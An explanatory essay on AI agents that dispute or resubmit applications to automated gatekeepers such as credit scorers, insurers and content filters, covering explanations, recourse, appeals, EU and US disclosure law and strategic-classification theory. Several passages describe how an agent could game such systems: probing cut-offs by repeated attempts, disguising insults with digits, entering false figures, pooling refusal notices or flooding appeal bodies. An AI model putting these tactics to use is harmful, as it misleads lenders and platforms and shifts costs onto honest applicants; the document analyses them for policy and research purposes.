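# AI agents that use explanations and appeals to get past automated decision systems

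## Automated gatekeepers, their explanations, and applicants with AI agents

Lenders, insurers, employers and online platforms use *gatekeepers*, automated systems that accept or refuse applications, claims or posts. Examples include models that score loan applications or assess insurance claims, and filters that block posts. People who are refused can often find out why, apply again, and appeal, which lets them correct mistakes and learn what would qualify them. Explanations, repeat applications and appeals also reveal something about how the gatekeeper decides, and applicants can use that information to try to get approved without meeting the standard behind the decision.

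An *applicant's agent* is an AI system that prepares, submits or disputes applications on a person's behalf. In *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in consumer finance for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Mills (2026) expects that many financial firms could have AI in almost every function by 2030, including underwriting and claims, and that consumers will soon have their own agents. One in five UK adults is already open to AI making financial decisions for them. These products are still new. *Your Customer's AI Agents Are Coming*, by the American credit-scoring company FICO, describes a staged demonstration in which a customer's agent, already holding three competing offers, asks for a 48-month car loan. The demonstration doesn't include a refusal, which is when problems would start.

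### One loan, from application to appeal

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) uses a large European bank's log of every scoring attempt on 242,011 loan applications. In one case, on 4 May 2009, a loan officer entered an application for a €4,000 consumer loan from a customer with a net income of €1,900 a month and existing liabilities of €23,000. The bank rated applicants from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), and its system automatically rejected anyone rated worse than 11. This customer was rated 12, and the officer could not overrule the rejection.

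Income and liabilities are *features*, recorded facts about the applicant that the gatekeeper uses. The bank wanted to know whether the customer would repay. This is the *target*, the fact the gatekeeper is meant to judge. Because repayment lies in the future, the bank can only estimate it from the features. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) calls the target the "key characteristic" and the features proxies, and attributes the whole problem of gaming to the gap between the two.

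Suppose the customer had applied online, with no officer involved. (The figures below are the bank's; the refusal notice and the appeal are hypothetical.) The customer can see from the form which facts the lender asks for, but not how much each one counts or what the lender looks up elsewhere. This bank also used an outside credit score, age and sex, and the customer's history with the bank. The decision adds only a yes or a no. A customer who could also see the rating would know that the application had missed approval by a single grade.

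The applicant then receives a refusal notice with an *explanation*, a statement of why the gatekeeper decided as it did. The law determines how much the explanation must contain, and that law is still changing. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a European right to an explanation will cover many high-risk AI systems from December 2027.

Some explanations only name a factor. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes one such kind, the "principal reasons" that US credit law requires. A lender can write "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" without giving the size of the shortfall. It can even write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The official commentary suggests two ways to pick the reasons, and both compare the applicant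 with an average of other applicants instead of measuring the distance to the cut-off.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and told that £45,000 would have been enough. In the general form they give, the score was *p* because certain variables had the values *v*, and it would have been *p′* if those variables had had the values *v′* and all others had stayed the same. Ideally, *v′* is as close to *v* as possible. The bank's log for the €4,000 loan contains a correct counterfactual, which is that the application would have passed with an income of €1,950 and liabilities of €10,000, but a smaller change might also have been enough.

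*Recourse* is advice on actions that would turn a refusal into an approval, although some papers, including *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (2026), use the word for the applicant's ability to do so. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) distinguish a counterfactual, the profile that would have won the loan, from the actions that would have produced that profile, and point out that the actions depend on how features affect one another in the world. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, someone told to raise their income takes a better-paid job, which resets their length of employment, and the lender refuses them again. The advice can also go out of date. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) makes the promise of approval conditional on the lender's model staying the same, and *We Need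 Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes printing such conditions on the notice. Its sample card for an applicant without savings states that the advice holds only if the applicant does not open a checking account before reapplying.

The customer can now submit a changed application, as the officer did in 2009. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the liabilities to €10,000, which improved the rating to 11. The officer then manually rejected the application and corrected the liabilities to €19,000. When that failed, the officer changed them back to €10,000 and booked the loan. Berg and colleagues call the case particularly striking because the final figure was plainly not a correction of an earlier mistake.

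Those attempts also showed the officer that, at an income of €1,950, the cut-off lies somewhere between €10,000 and €19,000 of liabilities. If more debt never helps an application, trying the midpoint of the remaining range each time would locate the cut-off to within €600 in four more attempts. A person who is allowed enough attempts can therefore work out a gatekeeper's rule even if it gives no reasons.

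Last, the customer can use an *appeal channel*, which is any route for disputing a decision or the data behind it. Examples range from the lender's own review desk to a regulator or an ombudsman (an official who settles consumer disputes). An appeal can reveal what data the lender held and what evidence a reviewer accepts. It can also lead to approval without a change in any feature.

### Five responses to a refusal

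Refused applicants who do not give up can respond in five ways. *Improvement* raises both the score and the target. *Better presentation* of true facts raises the score of an applicant whose prospects were already good, which makes the gatekeeper's estimate more accurate. *Gaming* changes the information the gatekeeper receives so that it makes a more favorable decision, without improving the target. *False statement* gives the gatekeeper untrue information. *Contestation* disputes the decision as wrong on the facts or the rules.

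The loan applicant in the table is applying to the bank described above. The insurance customer wants a discount that depends partly on data from a fitness tracker, and the target is future medical cost. The third person wants to publish a post that a filter has blocked as abusive.

| Response | Loan | Insurance | Content filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Pays off debt out of earnings until €10,000 is left | Takes up daily walking | Deletes the insult and keeps the argument |
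| Better presentation | Adds a second salary missing from the form | Links an older tracker that already holds a year of walks | Adds, truthfully, that the offensive phrase is a quotation from a court judgment |
| Gaming | Clears a credit card with a relative's money before applying, then borrows on the card again to pay the relative back | Straps the tracker to the dog | Keeps the insult and swaps some letters for digits |
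| False statement | Enters liabilities of €10,000, knowing they are €19,000 | Smokes, and declares otherwise | Presents an insult of their own as a quotation |
| Contestation | Shows that a debt on file belongs to a namesake | Shows that the insurer read another customer's tracker | Argues that the platform's rules exempt court documents |

The example of the dog wearing a step tracker comes from Bambauer and Zarsky. They use "gaming" as a neutral term, and by their definition nearly everyone does it. Pupils take crash courses for university entrance tests, and future home buyers run up and pay off credit cards to build a credit history. They also count false statements as gaming, calling them "altered input" as distinct from "altered conduct", but concede that the border between the two is blurred. Putting the tracker on a dog could be either, since the steps really happened. Keeping false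 statements separate is still useful because a document can expose a false figure, whereas the borrower who cleared the card with a relative's money can produce an accurate bank statement.

### Why the gatekeeper often cannot tell

Several of the responses in the loan column can leave the lender's file showing the same liabilities of €10,000. *Transparency, Detection and Imitation in Strategic Classification*, by Barsotti, Koçer and Santos, models a bank with this problem. Each person has a real income and a declared income. Repayment depends on the real income, but the bank's classifier receives only the declared one. Unless the bank has a separate means of detection, it cannot distinguish a person who earned more from one who only declared more.

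The European bank's data suggest how much evidence it takes to distinguish manipulation from honest correction. Officers made 1.83 scoring attempts per application on average, and any given retry might have been an honest correction, so Berg and colleagues examined how the loans later performed. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of attempts was associated with a 10 to 15 per cent higher default rate, after controls for loan, customer and officer. Attempts in quick succession predicted more default than slow ones, and so did reductions in recorded costs and liabilities, which are easier to fake than additional income. This is good evidence that manipulation was common. But the pattern was visible only across more than 100,000 loans and after borrowers had begun to default, so the bank could not have used it to decide what to do about one customer on the day. The earlier attempts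 were the bank's best clue, but its official systems kept only the last attempt on each application, and the others survived in a single risk-management database that it rarely used.

Content filters have the advantage of access to the whole post, so a more capable filter can recognise an insult disguised with digits. But it still cannot determine from the post alone whether a supposed quotation is real.

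### What an agent changes

All five responses take time and effort, which has limited how often people use them. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of AI agents in markets by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, argues that agents can persist through repeated failures at much lower marginal cost than people can. The argument is about markets in general, but applied to refusals and appeals, it suggests four hypotheses.

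The most direct effect of AI agents is to make applying easier. If another try takes almost no effort, applicants will retry after refusals they would now accept, and trial and error can make up for a vague notice. A lender can reduce this effect by charging for applications or limiting their number.

An agent can also make many attempts at once. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to collect quotes in parallel. Ten lenders' refusals of the same profile give an agent more information than one refusal does. They also expect cheap, customised job applications to flood employers and raise the cost of screening. Overloaded employers may then check each application less carefully. *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* describes how the benchmark can rise when many people improve their profiles at the same time, so volume could hurt applicants as well.

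A customer sees only one refusal, but a company that runs agents for thousands of customers could pool thousands of decisions, including both approvals and refusals. Barocas and colleagues warn that lenders who offer a wide range of explanations, or tools for exploring them, risk revealing enough to reconstruct the model. Pooled notices might reveal as much, even if each is harmless alone, provided that the company is allowed to combine its clients' data and the lenders' models do not change too quickly.

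The last hypothesis is that agents can win cases that deserve to lose by appealing persistently. A person may drop a sound complaint because the form is long, but an agent can write to every available body within every deadline and answer each rejection with a new letter. Complaint bodies have begun to receive submissions written with AI, and their records could show whether this persistence works.

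All of this would equally help a creditworthy applicant who is bad at paperwork. It makes every option in the table easier, so we can't tell from this which one people will choose.

### The chain the risk needs

For a refusal to become a way around the standard, four things must be true of the same case:

1. The reason is informative: the agent can work out from it what would change the decision.
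2. The agent can act on it, by changing something that the gatekeeper reads.
3. The change does not alter the target.
4. The gatekeeper does not notice.

A true reason for a refusal can fail to tell an applicant how to reverse it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for American public housing with assets over the $100,000 limit and a home of its own, either of which bars admission. A language model explained the refusal by citing only the assets, so a family that acted on the explanation would be refused again because of the home. When several reasons each suffice for refusal, fixing one of them works only if it shares a feature with all the others. In six of the seven rule systems that Arunkumar V encoded, no single correct reason was enough in at least 95 per cent of such refusals. (These are shares of the possible combinations of facts, so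 the figure for real applicants may differ.) The strongest commercial models did better, citing enough facts to make a reversal possible in 92 to 99 per cent of refusals with multiple reasons. Where the rules are public, as they are for housing, a capable agent could also read them directly instead of relying on the notice.

How much an agent can change depends on the feature. It can rewrite a cover letter in seconds but can't change a client's age or a default from three years ago. Cofone and Strandburg (2019) rest much of their case on such limits. They dispute the common claim that algorithms must stay secret to prevent gaming, arguing that gaming is possible only in a narrow range of situations, even with substantial disclosure. Among other things, they examine how easily people can alter the proxies and how closely the proxies are tied to what the decision-maker cares about. Agents plausibly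 weaken the argument that proxies are hard to alter, at least for proxies that consist of text. Agents don't change how closely a proxy is tied to the target, so a lender that relies on features that themselves drive repayment keeps most of its protection.

Detection is the step the gatekeeper's owner controls most. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) models institutions and the people they classify. It finds that recourse can encourage real improvement, but it assumes that the institutions offering it can also detect cheating afterwards.

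A loan officer, rather than an AI agent, got the €4,000 loan approved. The system showed the officer only a rating and a status, with no reasons, and the officer retried until the loan went through. The officer also had advantages that an outsider lacks: a bonus of up to a quarter of salary that depended on loan volume and not on defaults, and a bank that checked only a random sample of documents, after the loans had been paid out. An applicant's agent also enters the figures when it fills in a web form, but its success depends heavily on what the lender verifies before paying out.

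## What refused applicants must be told, and the dispute over secrecy

The loan officer in 2009 found the bank's cut-off by trial and error. Applicants today can often also demand reasons, but the answer they get depends on where they live and what they applied for. An American lender can usually comply by naming a few factors. A European lender that fully automates the decision may have to tell applicants what figures would have changed the result. Neither lender normally has to disclose its formula.

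### Credit refusals in the United States

Two federal statutes cover most credit refusals. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and its requirement that lenders explain refusals helps applicants spot discrimination. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones, so a lender cannot just say that the applicant missed a qualifying score.

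A reason as brief as "length of residence" can be specific in this sense. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. But a lender with a scoring system has to draw its reasons from the factors it scored, and it can't omit a principal factor just because the link to creditworthiness would look odd. An agent therefore gets a truthful list of the factors that hurt the application most, without weights or thresholds.

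The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when a refusal rests at least partly on a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects borrowers' records. The lender must name the bureau. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is recent credit inquiries. The applicant has 60 days to request a free copy of the report and can dispute anything in it.

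This right to dispute may be more useful to an agent than the notice. A bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete any item that is wrong or that it cannot verify. A genuine debt can therefore be deleted if the company that reported it doesn't answer in time, and the score may rise although the borrower is no more likely to repay. The bureau can restore the item if the company later certifies that it is accurate, and it can refuse to investigate disputes that it reasonably considers frivolous.

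The 2026 amendments to Regulation B left its rules on notices unchanged. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised three changes in April, effective 21 July, according to *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The Bureau narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, restricted special credit programmes run for profit, and removed the provisions on disparate impact. NCLC, a consumer-law organisation, explains disparate impact as liability for practices that look neutral but harm people in protected groups. Applicants who contest a refusal can no longer rely on the regulation to argue disparate impact, but they can still demand reasons.

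The Bureau also told lenders, in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, that using a complex algorithm does not excuse vague reasons. It can withdraw this guidance at will, but the duty to give specific reasons is in the regulation and would remain.

### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 22, a lender can still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. Where the lender relies on contract or consent, the applicant can contest the decision, give their side and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 lets applicants request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions.

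Lawyers argued for years about how much information that meant. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since answered much of the question in two judgments.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), a credit agency calculated a score and a lender then refused the loan, which is a common arrangement. The agency could claim that it had decided nothing, while the lender might not know how the score was calculated. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Applicants can therefore demand an explanation from the agency.

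The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) addressed what that explanation must contain. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. The company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her, including a score, suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought CK should receive much more:

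- the personal data that went into the assessment
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value
- a list of scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer

An agent could have used this almost as a manual. From the intervals alone, it could work out how far each change is worth taking. If all liabilities between €10,000 and €15,000 earned the same points, a borrower who owed €20,000 would gain points by paying off €5,000, but would gain no more until the total fell below €10,000.

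The CJEU required less. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. For a credit profile, the court suggested it could be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the court did not make it compulsory.

The court did not require disclosure of the formula, reasoning that a complex formula is not a concise and intelligible explanation. This reasoning weakens once applicants have AI agents, which can put a formula into plain words. If CK had had such an agent, she could have argued that the formula was meaningful to her because the agent could explain it.

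Trade secrets can still limit what applicants are told, but a company can't withhold information just by claiming it is secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU did not discuss gaming, but a lender worried about it would probably argue that its lending rule is a trade secret, which EU law defines partly as information that has commercial value because it is secret. A cut-off that works only while applicants don't know it might well qualify.

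These rights may shrink because the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Companies could also refuse, delay or charge for more access requests by claiming abuse. The GDPR already lets them refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive.

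An agent that files access requests only to map a lender's model would be a test case for any new rule on abuse. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, one opinion on the proposal argues that abuse should depend on abusive intention, not merely on using access for purposes other than data protection. Under that test, a person who wants the information to get a loan would probably be safe, but a company harvesting thousands of explanations might not be. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations with the other EU institutions were to come next, so the changes were still proposals at that point.

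### Newer European rules for credit, high-risk AI and online posts

A lender can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off each refusal. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive makes this less useful, because it covers any creditworthiness assessment that *involves* automated processing of personal data. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026, so the rights are only weeks old. Consumers depend on their own country's version of the rules.

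Under the directive, a lender that refuses an application must promptly inform the consumer, say whether it used automated processing, and explain how to contest the result. The consumer can then ask for a human to explain the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated part, and to review the decision. If the refusal is based on a database search, the lender must also identify the database. None of these requirements obliges the lender to state a threshold.

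Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* would also give people the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision from the *deployer*, the organisation that used the system. This right would cover decisions in which a human took part. It would apply to credit scoring, recruitment, and the pricing of life and health insurance, among other uses, but not to ordinary content filters. It would not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

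It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives December 2027 as the date. But the amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for these systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. This suggests that people can already use Article 86.

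But a lender has a good argument that Article 111 exempts it for any credit-scoring model in use today. Under that article, the act covers operators of high-risk systems that were in service before the delayed rules start in December 2027 only if the systems' design later changes significantly. A refused applicant who relied on Article 86 now would therefore risk losing on the date alone, and would do better to use the GDPR or the credit directive.

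Since February 2024, the Digital Services Act has required hosting services generally to give users reasons for decisions about their posts. A platform that removes a post must tell the user which facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, and which law or platform rule the post broke. The reasons must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible. Users of all but the smallest platforms then have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform cannot use software alone to decide the complaint. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions are not binding.

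### Fraud checks and representatives

Most of these regimes let institutions keep their fraud detection secret. The AI Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from its credit-scoring category. Platforms don't have to give a statement of reasons when they restrict deceptive, high-volume commercial content such as spam. American banks are not allowed to reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report, although a refused applicant can still demand the reasons for the credit decision. These exceptions let gatekeepers explain a score while concealing how they check the figures behind it.

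Anyone can show a refusal notice to an AI agent and send the letter it drafts. The law is more restrictive when the agent or its provider tries to act in the applicant's name. Under the GDPR, a lender can ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who is making an access request. Both the GDPR and the Digital Services Act let people appoint certain non-profit bodies to exercise some of their rights, but a company selling an agent would not qualify.

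In the United States, people can send a credit dispute directly to the company that reported the debt instead of to the credit bureau. The company need not investigate if it reasonably believes that a credit repair organisation submitted or prepared the dispute. Businesses that sell help with improving a credit record count as credit repair organisations, so a paid agent that promises higher scores could too. Platforms must warn people who frequently file manifestly unfounded complaints and, if they continue, stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. This makes it harder to keep appealing until someone gives in, at least if the platform can link the complaints to one person.

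### The same refusal under each set of rules

The notices below are invented and use the €4,000 loan application from 2009, with an income of €1,900 a month, liabilities of €23,000 and a rating of 12 where the bank required 11. They assume that software alone refused the loan. The credit score and card debt in the second notice are also invented, and the two American notices assume a US lender with the same scoring rule. The Digital Services Act doesn't cover loans, so its row uses the blocked post that quoted a court judgment.

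| Rules | What the applicant could receive | What an agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | "Excessive obligations in relation to income." | Debt and income mattered, but not by how much |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | "Your credit score was 610, on a scale from 300 to 850. Your card balances are too high compared with your limits. You can get a free copy of your report and dispute it." | A score to track and a file to search for errors, but not the lender's cut-off |
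| GDPR, on request | "We used your income, liabilities, credit score and history with us. With an income of €1,950 and liabilities of €10,000, and all else equal, we would have approved the loan." | A complete profile that passes |
| Consumer Credit Directive | "We refused your application after an automated assessment. You can ask a member of staff to explain and review it." On request: "Your debts are high for your income, which raises the risk that you will not repay." | The main concern, and a person to persuade |
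| AI Act, Article 86, once it applies | "A scoring model rated your application, and we refuse ratings below our minimum. The main element was your level of debt." | The model's role and the main obstacle |
| Digital Services Act | "An automated filter removed your post because the highlighted phrase breaks our rule against abuse. You can complain within six months." | Which words to change, or which exception to claim |

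The GDPR reply would help an agent most with the loan, because it contains figures that would meet the cut-off. If the lender offered several routes to approval, the agent could pick the one that is easiest to fake. But the lender usually has a month to respond, and it could give a less exact explanation and argue that this also satisfies the CJEU.

The Digital Services Act notice for a blocked post may be more useful in practice, even though it reveals less about the filter, because it arrives with the decision and concerns words that an agent can change immediately. A borrower who learns that liabilities of €10,000 would have been low enough still has to find €13,000, or make it look as if they have.

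### When the fear of gaming justifies secrecy

One argument for secrecy is that some features predict well only while applicants don't know they count. A lender might find, for example, that people who apply in the middle of the night default more often. If it discloses this, agents will submit every application at noon. The lender then loses a useful predictor, and it may charge honest borrowers more to cover the extra defaults. It could protect itself by relying more on facts that nobody can change, such as age or an old default, but applicants would then have less chance to improve their position.

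Bambauer and Zarsky take this problem seriously but do not assume that secrecy is the answer. They describe gaming as a series of moves and countermoves, which the law can encourage or discourage. These moves affect accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal autonomy, and may improve one while harming another. On this approach, a legislator who requires disclosure should also consider how gatekeepers will respond, since a rule meant to help applicants might lead lenders to use cruder features or ones that applicants are less able to change.

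Cofone and Strandburg think that this fear justifies far less secrecy than decision-makers claim. Their two tests, how easily people can alter a proxy and how closely it is tied to the target, lead to different conclusions for different parts of the same loan application. An applicant can't alter a past default, so disclosing that it counts creates little risk of gaming. Someone who really pays off debt becomes a safer borrower, so the lender can disclose this factor too, if it checks that the debt is gone for good. The hour of the application is trivial to change and has little to do with repayment, so the lender has a real argument for keeping that factor secret, though one could ask whether it should refuse loans on such grounds at all.

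Lenders also have reasons to prefer secrecy that are unrelated to gaming, since it hides their mistakes from applicants and their methods from competitors. A lender that cites gaming should therefore have to show which feature people would change and how this would harm its predictions. Under the CJEU's procedure for trade secrets, the lender can do this without first telling the applicant, because an authority or court can examine the rule and decide what to release. But this remedy is slow for someone who needs a loan. CK won a final decision in Austria in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the CJEU ruled in 2025.

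AI agents make more features easy to change, especially written ones, which strengthens the case for secrecy. But they also make it easier to discover a hidden rule through repeated attempts, as the loan officer did, so secrecy offers less protection. A lender that relies on secrecy would also need to limit retries.

### Gaming as an answer to poor proxies

Some gaming corrects a gatekeeper's mistake. Suppose a lender refuses a reliable person who has no credit history because they have never borrowed. They take out a credit card they don't need and pay it off each month until their score is high enough. They were a good risk all along, so the lender is now right to approve them. Forbidding this would punish them because the lender used credit history as a poor proxy for reliability. Applicants rarely choose the proxies, so it seems unfair to demand that they accept the results passively.

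But people who were rightly refused can use the same methods. Suppose a lender earns €400 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €2,000 on a default. It breaks even when one borrower in six defaults, so it refuses a group of 100 applicants, 25 of whom it expects to default. The 75 who would have repaid each have a reasonable complaint. But if all 100 get approved by gaming the system, the lender earns €30,000 from the loans that are repaid and loses €50,000 on the defaults.

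If only the 75 reliable applicants gamed the system, they and the lender would both be better off. But an agent can't count on its clients being reliable, because some misjudge their own prospects and others will lie. Gaming also favours people who can afford the unneeded card or the better agent. It is therefore a bad general remedy for poor proxies, though these problems don't make it wrong for a reliable applicant to do it. Such applicants can also show what the proxy missed by presenting their case better or contesting the decision, with evidence the lender can check.

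### Explanations that aim at understanding

*Explanation Hacking* (2024) is named for a danger in explanations meant to provide recourse. The paper argues that such explanations have conceptual pitfalls and ethical downsides, and that explanations of AI decisions should aim at understanding instead.

The loan shows how recourse advice could mislead even if it is true. Many changes might have led to approval, and the lender chooses which to mention. It could recommend opening a savings account with the lender itself, because that helps the score and also brings in business. Advice can also distract people from an error. If part of the €23,000 of debt belonged to a namesake, a customer told to reduce their liabilities might spend years paying off their own debts when they should have contested the record. An explanation that listed the debts and described their role in the decision would have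 exposed the mistake.

The case for recourse is that most refused applicants want the loan, and they can understand a refusal without knowing how to get approved. Wachter and colleagues designed counterfactual explanations partly to help people understand and contest decisions, so offering recourse can be compatible with those aims. A regulator could also require lenders to show the data they used alongside any advice, so that an applicant refused over a namesake's debt could spot the error.

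Explanations that help applicants understand the model would not necessarily reduce gaming either. A single counterfactual points an agent to one change, which the lender can prepare to verify, but an agent that understands how the model works can look for ways to get approved that the lender never considered. This risk depends on how detailed the explanation is, and a short account of the main factors might reveal less than an exact counterfactual.

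The score CK had received suggested good credit, but the operator's assessment indicated the opposite, so advice on improving her score would have been little use. The CJEU held that if the Austrian court established that the two differed, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the result of the actual profiling. CK needed that explanation to contest the refusal, whether or not she could also learn from it how to get the phone contract.

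## The theory of applicants who respond to a known decision rule

Disclosing a decision rule would be less risky for a lender if the rule still worked once every applicant knew it. Finding such rules is the aim of *strategic classification*, the study of decision rules whose subjects change their features in response to the rule. The theory assumes that changing a feature has a *manipulation cost*, in money, time or risk, and that applicants make the change only if approval is worth at least as much to them. AI agents matter to this theory mainly because they lower that cost.

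### The published rule and the best response

Most of this research builds on a model from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). The paper's opening example is a school that wants to admit children who will do well. Children whose parents own many books tend to do better, so the number of books is a useful predictor until parents learn that the school uses it and buy books they don't read.

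The model is a game with two moves. The gatekeeper publishes a rule *f*, which equals 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Each applicant sees the rule and can then change their original features *x* into other features *y*. If approval is worth *b* and the change costs *c*(*x*, *y*), the applicant's best response is

Δ(*x*) = the *y* that maximises *b* · *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

Applicants who already pass change nothing. The others look for the cheapest features that would pass and acquire them if they cost no more than *b*.

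The gatekeeper wants the right decision about each person as they were before the change. If *h*(*x*) is the right decision for someone with original features *x*, the gatekeeper's problem is to

choose *f* to maximise Pr[ *f*(Δ(*x*)) = *h*(*x*) ]

The probability is taken over the whole population of applicants, so the gatekeeper has to compare rules by the decisions they would produce after everyone has responded. No change an applicant makes affects *h*(*x*), so applicants cannot improve in this model.

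How hard it is to find the best rule depends on what it costs applicants to change their features. In the simplest case, each set of features has a cost and the applicant pays the difference, as when a family with 50 books buys 50 more. Hardt and colleagues call a slightly broader class of costs *separable*. With separable costs, the gatekeeper can rank applicants by what their features would cost to acquire, then use past cases to find the best cut-off efficiently. Hardt and colleagues also proved that, for costs in general, finding a rule very close to the best one is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP.

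### A loan score with one feature for sale

Suppose a lender calculates

Score = 0.5*R* + 0.5*U*

where *R* is the applicant's repayment record and *U* is unused credit, each from 0 to 100. The lender approves scores of 60 or more, and an honest score of 60 really does separate the borrowers it should approve from the rest. Approval is worth 30 to every applicant. Nobody can change *R*, but a point of *U* costs 1, for example in favours owed to the relative who briefly clears a credit card. Buying *U* doesn't make anyone more likely to repay.

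Applicants will spend up to 30, which adds 30 points to *U* and therefore 15 points to their score. With a threshold of 60, people with honest scores as low as 45 now get loans. The lender can respond by raising the threshold to 75, so that once again only applicants with honest scores of at least 60 get loans. But an applicant at 60, who used to get the loan without any gaming, now has to spend 30 to get it, which is all the loan is worth to them.

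Now an agent cuts the cost of *U* to 0.1 a point, perhaps by finding the cheapest short-term loan and timing each payment for the day the card company reports the balance. Raising *U* from 0 to 100 then costs 10, so every applicant can afford as much *U* as they need.

| Applicant | Honest score | Threshold 60, *U* costs 1 | Threshold 75, *U* costs 1 | Threshold 75, *U* costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
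| *R* = 80, *U* = 70 | 75 | Approved, pays 0 | Approved, pays 0 | Approved, pays 0 |
| *R* = 70, *U* = 50 | 60 | Approved, pays 0 | Approved, pays 30 | Approved, pays 3 |
| *R* = 60, *U* = 40 | 50 | Approved, pays 20 | Refused | Approved, pays 5 |
| *R* = 50, *U* = 0 | 25 | Refused | Refused | Approved, pays 10 |
| *R* = 40, *U* = 100 | 70 | Approved, pays 0 | Refused | Refused |

In the last column, an applicant's real *U* doesn't affect the decision. Everyone with an *R* of at least 50 can reach 75, and nobody else can. The lender approves a person with an honest score of 25 and refuses one with 70. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because it only moves the cut-off on *R*. The lender would make the same decisions if it dropped *U* from the score and approved everyone with an *R* of 50 or more, and applicants would avoid the expense of raising *U*.

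The applicant in the bottom row loses out even before the agent arrives, because *U* cannot go above 100. With *U* at 1 a point, raising the threshold restores the old dividing line only among people with an *R* of at least 50. At 0.5 a point, the threshold would have to be 90 and would restore the line only among people with an *R* of at least 80.

Gaming also leaves a trace in this example. Applicants who buy *U* stop at exactly 75, since more points wouldn't help them, so the lender could look for a cluster of applicants at the threshold. But at 0.1 a point, an agent could raise the score another five points for a cost of 1 and avoid the cluster.

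### Who pays for a higher threshold

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure what rules cost the people who deserve approval. They define the *social burden* of a rule as

*B*(*f*) = E[ the lowest cost of features that pass | the applicant deserves approval ]

Milli and colleagues assume that looking like a better prospect always costs more and looking like a worse one costs nothing. They prove that, if so, a gatekeeper that becomes more accurate by adjusting for gaming also increases the social burden. In the loan example, the lender could reasonably set the cutoff anywhere from 60, which ignores gaming, to 75, which fully offsets it. At 70, an applicant with an honest score of 60 would pay 20 instead of the 30 needed at 75, but the lender would wrongly approve people with honest scores between 55 and 60. Milli and colleagues think that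 a proper accounting of accuracy and social burden would put most institutions between these extremes. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) offers a way to include social costs when training a model, by adding a term that penalises them.

The burden can also be unequal. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. These Black borrowers would therefore have to raise their scores more to reach the same threshold, and the gap in burden grew as the threshold rose. The study used real scores and repayment records but assumed how hard it is to raise a score.

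Two groups with identical scores can bear different burdens if changing features is harder for one of them. When every change is *κ* times as hard for the second group, the difference in burden is *κ* − 1 times the first group's burden. For example, if each point of change adds 0.1 to the burden of applicants who have the agent and 1 to the burden of those who don't, *κ* is 10. At a threshold of 75, a person with an honest score of 60 then bears a burden of 3 with the agent and 30 without it.

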